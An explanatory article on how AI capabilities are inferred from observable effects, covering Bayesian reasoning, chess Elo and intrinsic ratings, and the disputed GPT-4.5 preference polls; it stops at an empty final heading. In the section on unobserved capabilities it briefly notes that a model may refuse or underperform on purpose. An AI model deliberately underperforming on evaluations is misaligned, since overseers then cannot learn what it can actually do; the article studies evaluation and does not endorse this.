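# Inferring unobserved AI capabilities from their observable effects

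## How a capability can be inferred from its effects

The capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the things it would manage to do under stated conditions, whether or not anybody has seen it do them. Developers and regulators want to know them before a system reaches the public, and forecasters want to know them to predict what comes next. People can often observe a capability directly, as when a bilingual lawyer checks whether a program translates contracts well. When they can't, they infer it from something they can record, such as users' votes, a test score, the hours a programmer saved, the time between one model and the next, or a company's revenue. Physicians similarly infer illnesses from symptoms, and examiners infer knowledge from exam papers. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out much about when such inferences are sound.

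### What a capability is

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on whether a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) can try to do anything. The word "would" is the most important part of the definition, because a model's test results may not show what it would reliably do. Their running example is a man called Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin can misjudge a vase in poor lighting and still have the skill. And if he has memorised the label of every vase in the test, a perfect score is no evidence that he has it.

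*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour. A model has the capability if its average score, over many questions and prompts, is significantly above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. The paper still allows for unobserved capabilities, because it separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. Calling a capability latent is therefore a claim about what the model would do under other conditions.

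Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core and treat everything around it as background, including the prompt, the procedure for choosing each next word, and the content filters a company adds. Changing the background can change the results a great deal, so a claim that a model can do something is incomplete unless it specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the instructions.

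An observable effect is anything people can record that a capability would help to explain. The evaluator is the person, program or institution that judges what a system did. Elicitation is the effort to get a system to show what it can do, by prompting, tools or further training. With further training, it becomes hard to distinguish bringing out a skill from teaching one. A rival explanation is another cause that would produce the same effect without the capability.

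A high test score can have a rival explanation, as it did for BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts that BERT relied partly on a shortcut. It treated any sentence built from the words of the premise as following from the premise. By that rule, "the dog bit the man" implies "the man bit the dog". The shortcut mostly gives the right answer on ordinary test items, but BERT's performance fell when experimenters wrote items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

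### Four ways a capability can go unobserved

A capability may exceed what the evaluator can check. If an AI system writes a proof that only a few mathematicians could follow, most readers can't judge the proof themselves and have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a stronger checker accepts it.

A model may fail to show a capability it has, often for mundane reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can track what a misinformed person believes. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant competence through the probabilities it assigns to alternative endings of the text. A model may also refuse a request or underperform on purpose.

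Outsiders may be unable to observe a capability because they lack access to the system. A company can run a system internally for months, and its staff can test it as they please while everyone else sees only product releases, public statements and sales figures. The people who can observe the capability also choose what to publish about it, which makes it harder for outsiders to assess.

Testers may prefer a new model without being able to say what makes it better. Until someone can describe the improvement, nobody can write a test for it, and the testers' preference is the only evidence of it.

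Several of these obstacles can apply to the same system, as when a company keeps private a model whose mathematics few people could check anyway. Identifying which obstacles apply still matters because they have different remedies. If a judge cannot follow the proof, better prompting will not help, nor will outside access help a tester who cannot say what has improved.

Studies of a model's internal states can add to an inference about its capabilities but cannot replace it, because somebody must still interpret the evidence. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* holds that researchers can currently discover what advanced models can do only by watching or testing them, because developers create such models through training and do not design their workings. That claim is slightly too strong, since studies of internal states also bear on what a model can do, as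 Harding and Sharadin point out.

### From an effect to its best explanation

In inference to the best explanation, a reasoner compares the hypotheses that would account for the evidence and accepts the one that accounts for it best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) introduces the idea with someone who enters the kitchen in the morning, finds crumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and concludes that a housemate got up for a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have staged the table as a joke. Both explanations are consistent with the evidence, but they are more contrived.

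Astronomers have applied the same reasoning to objects nobody had seen, with mixed results. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently inferred an eighth planet, and astronomers searching for it discovered Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan does not exist, and Mercury's orbit was not satisfactorily explained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

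Inference to the best explanation can fail because reasoners compare only the hypotheses they have thought of, and the true one may not be among them. This weakness is usually called "the best of a bad lot", a phrase from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Peter Lipton proposed accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough in itself, but philosophers still have no agreed criterion for "good enough". Gilbert Harman had set a stricter condition in 1965, that the reasoner must be able to reject all the alternative hypotheses before drawing the conclusion (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*).

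The evidence often fits more than one explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a customer who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, which would cost $12, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the data rule out some hypotheses but are consistent with several others. Similarly, a good test score alone can't show whether an AI has a skill or has memorised the answers if either would produce that score.

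Philosophers disagree about how worrying this is. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that their evidence supported equally well, so they should expect that such theories exist now. Philip Kitcher replies that a bare possibility is no reason for doubt, and that doubters should produce the rival theory. Both views are useful in judging AI systems. Evaluators cannot act on the mere possibility that some unknown cause explains a score. But BERT's shortcut was consistent with its good scores from the start, and evaluators could not consider that explanation until someone thought of it.

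### Weighing an effect with Bayes' rule

Explanations do not have to be accepted or rejected outright. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the degree to which an effect should shift belief. With S for "the model has the skill" and E for the effect:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / ( P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S) )

P(S) is the prior, the probability an evaluator assigns to the skill before seeing the effect. P(S | E) is the posterior, the probability after seeing it. Calculating the posterior also requires two likelihoods, which are the probability of the effect if the model has the skill and the probability of the effect if it doesn't.

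Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability that a model has a skill is 20%, and the model then solves a hard problem. A model with the skill would have a 60% chance of solving it, and a model without the skill would have a 10% chance, say because the answer had leaked into its training data. Out of 1,000 models, we would expect 200 to have the skill and 120 of those to solve the problem. Of the 800 without the skill, we would expect 80 to solve it. So 120 of the 200 models that solve the problem have the skill, which makes the posterior probability 60%.

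If the evaluator now establishes that the answer did not leak, the chance that an unskilled model answers correctly falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Only 8 unskilled models then pass, so 120 of the 128 models that pass, or about 94%, have the skill. The model's answer is the same in both calculations, but the second excludes leakage as an explanation. In general, an effect is evidence of a capability to the extent that it excludes rival explanations.

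If the model fails instead, the probability of that failure is 0.4 with the skill and 0.9 without it. Then 80 of the 800 expected failures come from models with the skill, so the posterior probability that this model has it is 10%.

Evaluators who start from different priors end up in different places, as the following figures show for the same likelihoods.

| Prior | After a success, leak possible | After a success, leak excluded | After a failure, leak possible |
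|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 76% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 98% | 31% |

The sceptic who starts at 5% and the enthusiast who starts at 50% can see the same success and still disagree about whether the model probably has the skill, as long as a leak could explain the result. Once a leak is ruled out, both think it probably does. Some arguments about AI capabilities that seem to come from differences in temperament are of this kind, and investigating the rival explanation would do more to settle them than further debate about priors.

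The likelihood without the skill must account for every other explanation, including luck, shortcuts, human help, grading errors, and causes nobody has thought of. It must also account for how the success came to be known. Suppose the 0.1 is the chance of a lucky success on each independent attempt, and a developer makes twenty attempts but reports only that the model solved the problem, just as it would after a single attempt. An unskilled model would succeed at least once with a probability of about 88%, so the report raises the probability that the model has the skill only from 20% to roughly 22%.

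### Why failure usually counts for less

In the example, a success multiplies the odds in favour of the skill by 6, or by 60 once the leak is excluded, while a failure divides them by only 2.25. Failure is weaker evidence here because the problem is hard enough that even a skilled model fails it 40% of the time, so failures are common with or without the skill. On easy items, failure is the stronger evidence. If a skilled model answers a true-or-false question correctly 95% of the time and an unskilled one guesses, a right answer less than doubles the odds and a wrong one divides them by ten. The disputed capabilities mostly concern hard tasks, where a success is stronger evidence than a failure.

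Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, apply to AI two terms from educational testing for the ways a result can mislead. The slip probability is the chance of a wrong answer despite the necessary skills (0.4 above), and the guess probability is the chance of a right answer without them (0.1). They argue more broadly that a benchmark score, which people present as a measurement, is an inference that presupposes a theory of what being capable means.

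They also explain why more results can add little evidence. If failures were independent, ten in a row would lower the example's posterior to below one in ten thousand. The usual statistical models assume that errors are random and unrelated to ability. Jo and Wilson find this assumption tolerable for people but systematically false for current AI systems, whose results change with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. One badly chosen prompt can cause all ten failures, in which case the last nine add little. The same is true of ten successes on questions from a single leaked file.

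A single failure also doesn't show what went wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists possible causes such as ambiguous wording, an unstable output and a fault in the software that reads the answer, and it treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Even when a system does lack an ability, it can be hard to tell which one. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) describe an agent in a simulated 3D space that must fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent has to register that the hidden reward still exists, remember where it is, and find a way there. If it fails, it may lack any of these abilities. If it does well on other tasks that demand memory and navigation, the more likely problem is its understanding of hidden objects.

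Burden and colleagues turned this into a statistical method and applied it to 68 agents from a competition, using 69 tasks that varied in the size, distance and position of the reward. They estimated each agent's navigation and vision separately, along with any bias to the left or right, and showed that agents with similar overall performance can have quite different abilities. The method needs tasks whose demands somebody has already analysed, which is feasible for a simple arena but much harder for an ability like doing good research.

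### Questions to put to any such inference

Four questions follow from all this, and they apply to a chess rating as much as to a sales figure.

1. What did people actually observe?
2. What capability did they infer from it?
3. What else could explain the observation?
4. What further evidence would tell the explanations apart?

An inference is easily mistaken for an observation. The claim that a model can do advanced mathematics may rest on one correct answer to one problem, under conditions that only the developer knows. Identifying rival explanations for that answer requires some knowledge of how it was produced, including who chose the problem, who graded the answer and how many attempts came before it. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, also matters. For example, Kevin's success with vases of another dynasty would be evidence of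 his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

The most useful evidence for the last question is a result that the competing explanations predict differently. If a model gives 57 as the sum of 23 and 34, an evaluator can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then replace the plus sign with the word "plus", which should not. A model that memorised the answer is likely to fail the first check. For harder mathematics, a problem written after the model's training ended serves the same purpose. When a capability is unobserved, however, the test that would decide between the explanations may require the very thing that is missing, whether that is a competent judge, a cooperative model, access to the system or a description of what to look for. Without that test, each explanation remains as probable as it was before, and the conclusion should be no more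 confident than those probabilities justify.

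## Chess ratings: measuring players stronger than the judges

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell who won a game, even if they could not have found the winner's moves. Chess players have long used this fact to measure skill beyond their own, and more recently to measure programs that no person can beat. The observable effects are wins, draws and losses. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Playing Strength*, people infer strength from results against other players rather than measuring it absolutely.

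### From results to a rating

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American chess master and physics professor, designed the rating system that the World Chess Federation (FIDE) uses. Every player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the share of the points that each should expect to score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score E is:

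E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

| Rating difference (d) | Expected score (E) |
|---|---|
| -800 | 1% |
| -400 | 9% |
| -200 | 24% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +200 | 76% |
| +400 | 91% |
| +800 | 99% |

The formula is easier to read as odds. Each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the expected ratio of the stronger player's score to the opponent's by ten. A player rated 400 points higher is therefore expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and one rated 800 points higher a hundred times as much. Plotted against d, the expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest when the players are equal and nearly flat when one is much stronger.

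Ratings change when results differ from the formula's predictions. A player predicted to score 6 points in ten games gains rating points by scoring 7 and loses them by scoring 5. A factor called K determines how many. Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* explains that FIDE's K for juniors and newcomers is four times its K for anyone who has ever been rated 2400 or more, so their ratings move faster. On FIDE's scale a master has about 2200 and a grandmaster 2500 or more, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Only the differences between ratings affect the formula's predictions, so adding 1,000 to every rating would leave them unchanged.

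### How progress disappears against a fixed opponent

A player who climbs from 200 rating points below an opponent to 200 above raises their expected score from 24% to 76%. Climbing another 400 points, from 400 above to 800 above, adds only 8 percentage points.

Suppose an engine (a chess-playing program) gains exactly 50 rating points a year while the human champion stays at the same level. It starts 800 points behind and scores 1% in their matches. After twelve years it still scores only 24%, and sceptics can reasonably call it no match for the champion. Eight years later it scores 76%. Twelve years after that it scores 99%, and someone who watched only these matches would conclude that the rapid progress had ended long ago. The engine improved by the same amount every year, but more than half of the total change in its score happened in the middle eight of the thirty-two years.

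Real engines also improved fairly smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found mostly regular progress from 1984 to 2018 in the best program's rating on a Swedish list of chess computers, with one notable jump in 2008. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best people. Testers could keep choosing stronger human opponents until programs surpassed the best players.

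More games help, but the number required grows quickly as the opponent gets weaker. Suppose an engine improves by 100 points and every game ends in a win or a loss. Against a formerly equal opponent, its expected score over 100 games rises from 50 to 64. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, it rises from 99.0 to 99.4, and detecting that change as reliably would take about 4,000 games. Regan counts only a few hundred games in all the notable matches between people and computers under standard tournament conditions over forty years.

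The estimate also becomes unstable near a perfect score. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams by 5.5 points to 0.5, which gives Hydra an advantage of about 417 rating points under Elo's formula. If Adams had drawn one more game, the estimate would have fallen to 280, and if he had lost all six, it would have been infinite, since no finite rating difference predicts a score of 100%. A clean sweep therefore gives only a lower bound on the winner's rating.

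### Engines as opponents for engines

Developers solved part of this problem by having engines play each other. A volunteer group called CCRL publishes ratings from such games. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)* (Banks, July 2026) includes a list for a chess variant with altered starting positions. Stockfish 18 was first at 3827, and an engine called Icarus was 22nd at 3705. The 122-point difference means Stockfish should take about 67% of the points between them, which testers can easily confirm over a few hundred games. If we could put Carlsen's peak rating on the same scale, the two engines would score 99.6% and 99.1% against him, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

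But we can't put Carlsen on that scale. As Regan points out, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. A rating has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)* (2026) rated the same Stockfish 18 at 4103 on a list for another variant, 276 points above its July rating. The ratings differ because the two lists have different opponents and conditions.

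Even differences in rating may not carry over from engine lists to games against humans. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Larry Kaufman compared two engines he had worked on, Rybka and its later rival Komodo. Komodo was roughly 300 points stronger on the engine lists but only about 200 points stronger in handicap matches against grandmasters. He suggests this is because weaker human players choose openings that tend to lead to draws, whereas the lists use randomised openings. The comparison is rough because his figures are round and the matches took place years apart.

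Kaufman also describes how an engine's preparation can affect its results. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin drew only two of eight games against Rybka, though he moved first in every game. Kaufman had chosen Rybka's openings to avoid easy draws, and he thinks Benjamin might have drawn several more games against a normal set. The result depended on both the engine and its openings, much as a language model's test score depends on its prompt and tools.

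Forecasters also drew conflicting conclusions from games between engines. Ken Thompson played his program Belle against itself at different search depths and found a gain of about 200 rating points for each extra ply (one move by one side). In a follow-up, he and Joe Condon found that the gains shrank at greater depths. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from similar experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team projected that their machine, Deep Thought, would reach a rating of 3400 with deeper search. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Regan places it between the two projections. Both groups had good data on how one program compared with another, but they disagreed about how far they could extrapolate from it.

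Draws also make it possible to estimate an upper limit on ratings. In his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan considers it plausible that today's best engines, with a little randomness added to their choices, could score at least 25% against any opponent, including a perfect one. If so, under Elo's formula no player could be rated more than about 200 points above them. This estimate doesn't require games against a perfect player, but it depends on the 25% figure, which nobody can measure directly.

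### Judging the moves

Regan's main work rates players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. These intrinsic ratings can be used to compare players who never met, and they do not depend on an opponent's blunders. They also draw on more data. Regan (2012) estimates in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional who plays 50 games in a year makes about 1,500 important decisions in them. He uses a chess engine to evaluate the moves, and compares the method to "Solitaire Chess", a magazine feature in which readers guess the moves of a master game and earn points for good guesses.

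Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the engine Rybka 3. For each position it assigned values to the available moves, measured in pawns. The two researchers then fitted a statistical model of how a fallible player chooses among them. If p₀ is the probability of playing the best move, the probability of playing another move i is:

pᵢ = p₀^(e^((δᵢ/s)^c))

Here δᵢ is the loss in value from playing move i, scaled down when one side is already ahead. The number s describes a player's sensitivity to small differences in value and is lower for stronger players. The number c describes how consistently a player avoids bad moves. The probabilities must add up to one.

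In an even position with only two reasonable moves, one a pawn worse than the other, the model gives a player rated around 2700 a 10% chance of choosing the worse move and a player rated around 1600 a 21% chance. These figures use the values that Regan and Haworth fitted to players at each level. One such choice is weak evidence of a player's level, but thousands can distinguish the two.

The fitted values changed smoothly with players' Elo ratings, which is good evidence that both methods measure much the same skill. Players around 2700 chose Rybka's first move 56% of the time, and players around 1600 did so 43% of the time. To rate somebody, Regan fits s and c to that person's moves, uses them to predict the average error on a standard set of positions, and converts the result to the Elo scale:

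Intrinsic rating = 3571 - 15,413 × average error

Estimates for individuals can still be rough. For 31 leading players at the 2011 Canadian Open, the average intrinsic rating was within 50 points of the average based on results. But one player was rated 2595 based on his results and 2154 based on his moves. His 219 moves were too few for a precise estimate, and Regan's wider margin of error ran from 1610 to 2698.

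Move quality can also help test whether a player's good results came from secret engine help. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* (Haworth, Biswas and Regan, 2011) discusses skill assessment as a way to discourage both cheating and unjustified accusations of it.

The formula also shows why the method needs a strong reference. No player can have an average error below zero, so nobody can score above 3571, and the practical limit is much lower. When a player finds a better move than Rybka does, the method records an error. Regan acknowledges that the rating "is really measuring similarity to RYBKA 3" and that it probably stops distinguishing players before 3100. At the 2015 World Computer Chess Championship, the winner, Jonny, scored 7 out of 8 points but received an intrinsic rating of 2970, while the next four programs together received 3035. The margins of error overlap, so this does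 not prove that the method ranked them wrongly, but the method could not identify the winner from the moves.

A stronger reference engine raises the limit on the playing strength that can be measured, but a limit remains. In his 2025 notes, Regan estimates the strength of his current engine analysis at about 3100 to 3200 and trusts it up to about 3100. Leading engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time at the depths he uses, so even an excellent player will often disagree with whichever engine is used as the reference.

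The judge does not always have to be far stronger than the player, however. Regan and Haworth estimated Rybka's rating at only about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they could run, no better than the strongest players in their sample. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko compared world champions using various engines and report in ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that the rankings changed relatively little when they changed the engine or its search depth. This is probably because a weaker judge's mistakes partly cancel out over many moves if they don't favour any particular player. They would not cancel out if the judge consistently misjudged the stronger player's moves.

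Simple endgames need no judge, because computers have worked out the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. In 1978, Thompson used an early table of such results to defend a king and rook against grandmaster Walter Browne's king and queen. The table showed that Browne could force a win within the fifty moves allowed. He failed at his first attempt, then studied the endgame extensively and won his second on move 50. No such table exists for positions with more pieces, so intrinsic ratings there depend on an engine's judgement.

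### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Observers can tell from results who is stronger even when they understand none of the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that one player is better than another. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky can only guess the best move by his own modest standards, so he would predict the same move for either player in any given position. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he expects Kasparov to win, and a loss or a draw would count against that belief.

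He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can confidently predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. This requires knowing that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. Elo's formula quantifies the same kind of expectation. It gives Kasparov, at his peak rating of 2851, an expected score of 81% against a grandmaster rated 2600, without using any information about his moves.

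Some readers replied that this is nothing special. One commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that anyone can predict that many coin tosses will come out close to half heads without being able to predict a single toss, and coins are not intelligent. Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C, where we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on.

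These replies show that a predictable outcome reached by unpredictable steps is not enough to establish intelligence. They weaken the claim about Kasparov less, because his opponents are trying to stop him from winning and most other players could not beat them. The reader who gave the thermostat example also points out that Kasparov's record of beating ordinary masters is what justifies the prediction. Yudkowsky explains what we should predict if we believe a player has superior skill, but observers need past results to know which player has it.

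Yudkowsky says the prediction requires knowing Kasparov's goal and what counts as success. If Kasparov were secretly trying to lose, his strength would make a loss more likely. Success is unusually clear in chess, because the rules define checkmate and a beginner can recognise it. Regan and Haworth similarly say their method can be used elsewhere only if the available choices have well-defined values.

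Most work does not meet these conditions. People can still ask judges to choose between two pieces of work and put the votes into Elo's formula, as some websites do with chatbots. A "win" then means that a voter preferred one answer, so an improvement that voters can't recognise won't raise the rating. Logistic models of benchmark scores count correct answers instead of votes, but someone must first establish what the correct answers are.

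Some jobs are close to chess in that a non-expert can check the result. If an AI system claims to have made a program faster without changing its output, a person who can't follow the code can still time both versions and compare their outputs. Legal work is only partly like this. A client who understands no law can see whether a lawyer wins in court, although the verdict also depends on the facts of the case. But if the lawyer advises the client not to sue, there will be no verdict, and the client may never find out whether the advice was good.

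## GPT-4.5: an improvement testers reported and voters did not prefer

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a language model that many experienced users thought was better than earlier ones in ways they struggled to describe. When members of the public voted on unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-4.5 and an older model, they mostly preferred the older model's.

### What OpenAI and its testers reported

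OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) described the model as the company's largest and best for chat, with a better grasp of nuance, stronger aesthetic intuition and greater "EQ", or emotional intelligence. In one example, a user is upset about failing a test. GPT-4.5 offers brief sympathy and asks whether the user wants to talk or be distracted, while the reply shown for comparison is a six-point list of advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written ten days before the launch that trying the model was a "feel the AGI" moment among "high-taste testers", as BGR reported. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.

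OpenAI measured a more modest preference. Its testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, its previous general-purpose model, in 56.8%, 57.0% or 63.2% of queries, depending on the category. In its announcement, OpenAI does not describe the testers or say whether they knew which model had written which answer. These shares correspond to a lead of about 48 to 94 rating points under Elo's formula. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* (2025) quotes the AI commentator Nathan Labenz, who identified the 63% as the result for professional queries and pointed out that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only about 70 to 30.

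GPT-4.5 also did better than GPT-4o on tests with right answers. It correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 71.4% of a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o scored 38.2% and 53.6%. But GPT-4.5 scored only 36.7% on a mathematics competition where o3-mini, a small reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering, scored 87.3%. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists its price as $75 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, thirty times the price of GPT-4o.

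### Karpathy's polls

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, had used GPT-4.5 for a few days before its launch. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an "odd" model, question its price* quotes his launch-day post in full. Karpathy believed that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power to pretrain GPT-4.5 (train it initially on large amounts of text) as it had for GPT-4. He thought everything was a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. GPT-4 had given him the same impression two years earlier, when he and others at a hackathon had trouble finding clear examples of its advantage over GPT-3.5.

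Since the model had no special training in reasoning, he expected the gains to show in creativity, humour and general understanding. He wrote five amusing prompts, posted each model's answers on X as images, and asked people to vote for the better answer to each. He planned to reveal which model wrote each answer after eight hours. *GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on Investing.com, reports the results.

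| Prompt | Share of votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4, which answers back | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticising OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient mythology | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

Karpathy was surprised because he thought GPT-4.5 was better in tone, cadence and creativity. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), he preferred its answer in all five cases and suggested that "high taste" explained the gap between his preferences and the voters', since he noticed details that casual users missed, such as a punchier insult or a more sophisticated rhyme scheme. One person replied that the voters had poor taste.

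The polls and OpenAI's own comparison may have tested GPT-4.5 against different models. Karpathy wrote that the other answers came from "4", whereas Willison names GPT-4o. OpenAI had released several models between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *On GPT-4.5* argued that people were confusing them. The commenter put GPT-4o at roughly "GPT-4.25" and thought it would be easy to find examples where GPT-4.5 beat the GPT-4 of March 2023.

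### What the votes can and cannot rule out

Chance could explain some of the results if few people voted. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 43% and 56% would both be consistent with a tie, but 35% would not. With 400 votes, the margin is about five points, and none of the five results would be consistent with a tie.

But the number of voters matters less than the number of prompts. Each poll compared one answer from each model, so even a million votes would only establish which of those two texts people liked better. Suppose most readers would prefer GPT-4.5's answer on 57% of prompts like Karpathy's. GPT-4.5 would still lose at least four polls out of five about 11% of the time. If the models were equally good, it would do so about 19% of the time. The result therefore shifts the odds toward the models being equally good by a factor of only 1.7, which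 is weak evidence against OpenAI's figures. The size of the losses adds some evidence, but it comes from the same five pairs of answers.

The answers in each pair may have hardly differed. A LessWrong commenter wrote that a reader who didn't know about the dispute would mainly notice how similar they were, and found them bad in the same way, with unfunny stand-up and childish poetry. Mowshowitz agreed with the majority on all but one of the polls, and said that in his three "mistakes" he disliked both answers and picked the less awful one. He also asked Anthropic's model Claude which model wrote each answer and which answer was better, and its guesses seemed random.

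However, similarity is a poor explanation for the 35% results, because voters who can't tell two answers apart should split roughly evenly. The theory that voters lacked the taste to notice GPT-4.5's improvements has the same problem, since people who don't notice an advantage have no reason to vote against it. For three polls to come out near 35%, voters must have liked something about the older model's answers. They may have liked broader jokes or simpler rhymes, or the older answers may really have been better.

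Voters may have preferred the more accessible text. The writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems stark and obvious, and linked the vote to research in which people often preferred GPT-4's poetry to that of great human poets. If voters did prefer the more accessible text, they accurately reported what they enjoyed, and the disagreement is about whether enjoyment is the right measure of writing ability.

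Length and layout may also have influenced the votes. The two replies in OpenAI's example about the failed test differ so much in length and format that it is hard to tell how much emotional intelligence would affect a reader's preference. Someone who wants advice might reasonably choose the list.

Another possibility is that GPT-4.5 did improve, but on tasks the vote didn't test. All five prompts asked for humorous or fanciful writing, whereas the model's best result with OpenAI's testers was on professional queries. The software company Box, which was about to offer GPT-4.5 to its customers, reported that it correctly extracted 19 percentage points more of the requested details from legal contracts than GPT-4o did. That is a large improvement on a task with checkable answers.

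It is also unclear what testers meant by "EQ". The video review *GPT 4.5 - not so much wow* tested GPT-4.5 with a message from a user who says his wife "playfully" draws blood from his toes with scissors while he sleeps, and who wants help understanding American humour. GPT-4.5 congratulated him on his honeymoon and only later mentioned that this could be concerning. A Claude model addressed the harm almost at once, which the reviewer considered the more emotionally intelligent response. Testers could rank the two models in opposite orders depending on whether they took "EQ" to mean warmth or good judgement about people.

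Finally, the enthusiasts may have been mistaken. Many knew which model they were using and had heard that it was special, and some had waited two years for it. The same review describes Karpathy's five examples as ones where he already thought GPT-4.5 had done better. If he picked them for that reason, his preference for all five answers adds no evidence, and the vote counts somewhat more against GPT-4.5, since the examples should have favoured it. In a later post that Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy worried that informal tests like his were misleading because of confirmation bias and small samples, and concluded, "I don't really know how good these models are right now."

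### A test that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use several hundred prompts of different kinds and new answers from both models. Judges would not know which model wrote each answer, and they would see some pairs twice with the positions swapped, to check whether their preferences were stable. One group of judges would be ordinary users, and the other would be people with demonstrated skill, such as editors who can reliably tell a good passage from a deliberately worsened copy. The explanations predict different results for this experiment.

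| Explanation | Skilled judges | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Voters missed a real gain | Consistently prefer GPT-4.5 | Show no preference, or prefer the older model for other reasons |
| The gain lay in other tasks | Prefer GPT-4.5 only on those tasks | Same, if they can judge the tasks |
| The answers hardly differed | Often change their choice on repeated pairs | Split about evenly |
| Length or style decided | Preference shrinks when length and layout match | Same |
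| Enthusiasts were swayed by the name | Prefer GPT-4.5 only when they see the labels | No change from the polls, which had no labels |

The number of judgements needed depends on the size of the preference. To detect a true preference of share p, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, an experimenter needs about this many independent votes:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

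Detecting a 57% preference requires about 400 votes, compared with about 110 for a 63% preference and about 4,900 for a 52% preference. The votes need to be on different prompts to support a conclusion about the models rather than about one pair of texts.

More votes can't correct a mistake that most voters make. In a hypothetical poll, a tenth of voters recognise the better answer and choose it 90% of the time. The rest are drawn to a simpler joke and choose the better answer only 30% of the time. The better answer then gets 36% of the vote on average (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%). With a hundred votes the result might be 30% or 42%, and with a million it would be almost exactly 36%. Because the larger poll is more precise, anyone who takes it as a measure of quality will be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

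Mowshowitz, who believed GPT-4.5 did have better taste, warned that "taste" can become circular if it only means whatever people with taste prefer. If skilled editors judged separately and agreed, that would show they were responding to something in the text, but they might only be following the same fashion. An outside measure would help. For example, if editors think one model is funnier, comedians could perform both models' material and record the laughter.

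### What crowd leaderboards measure

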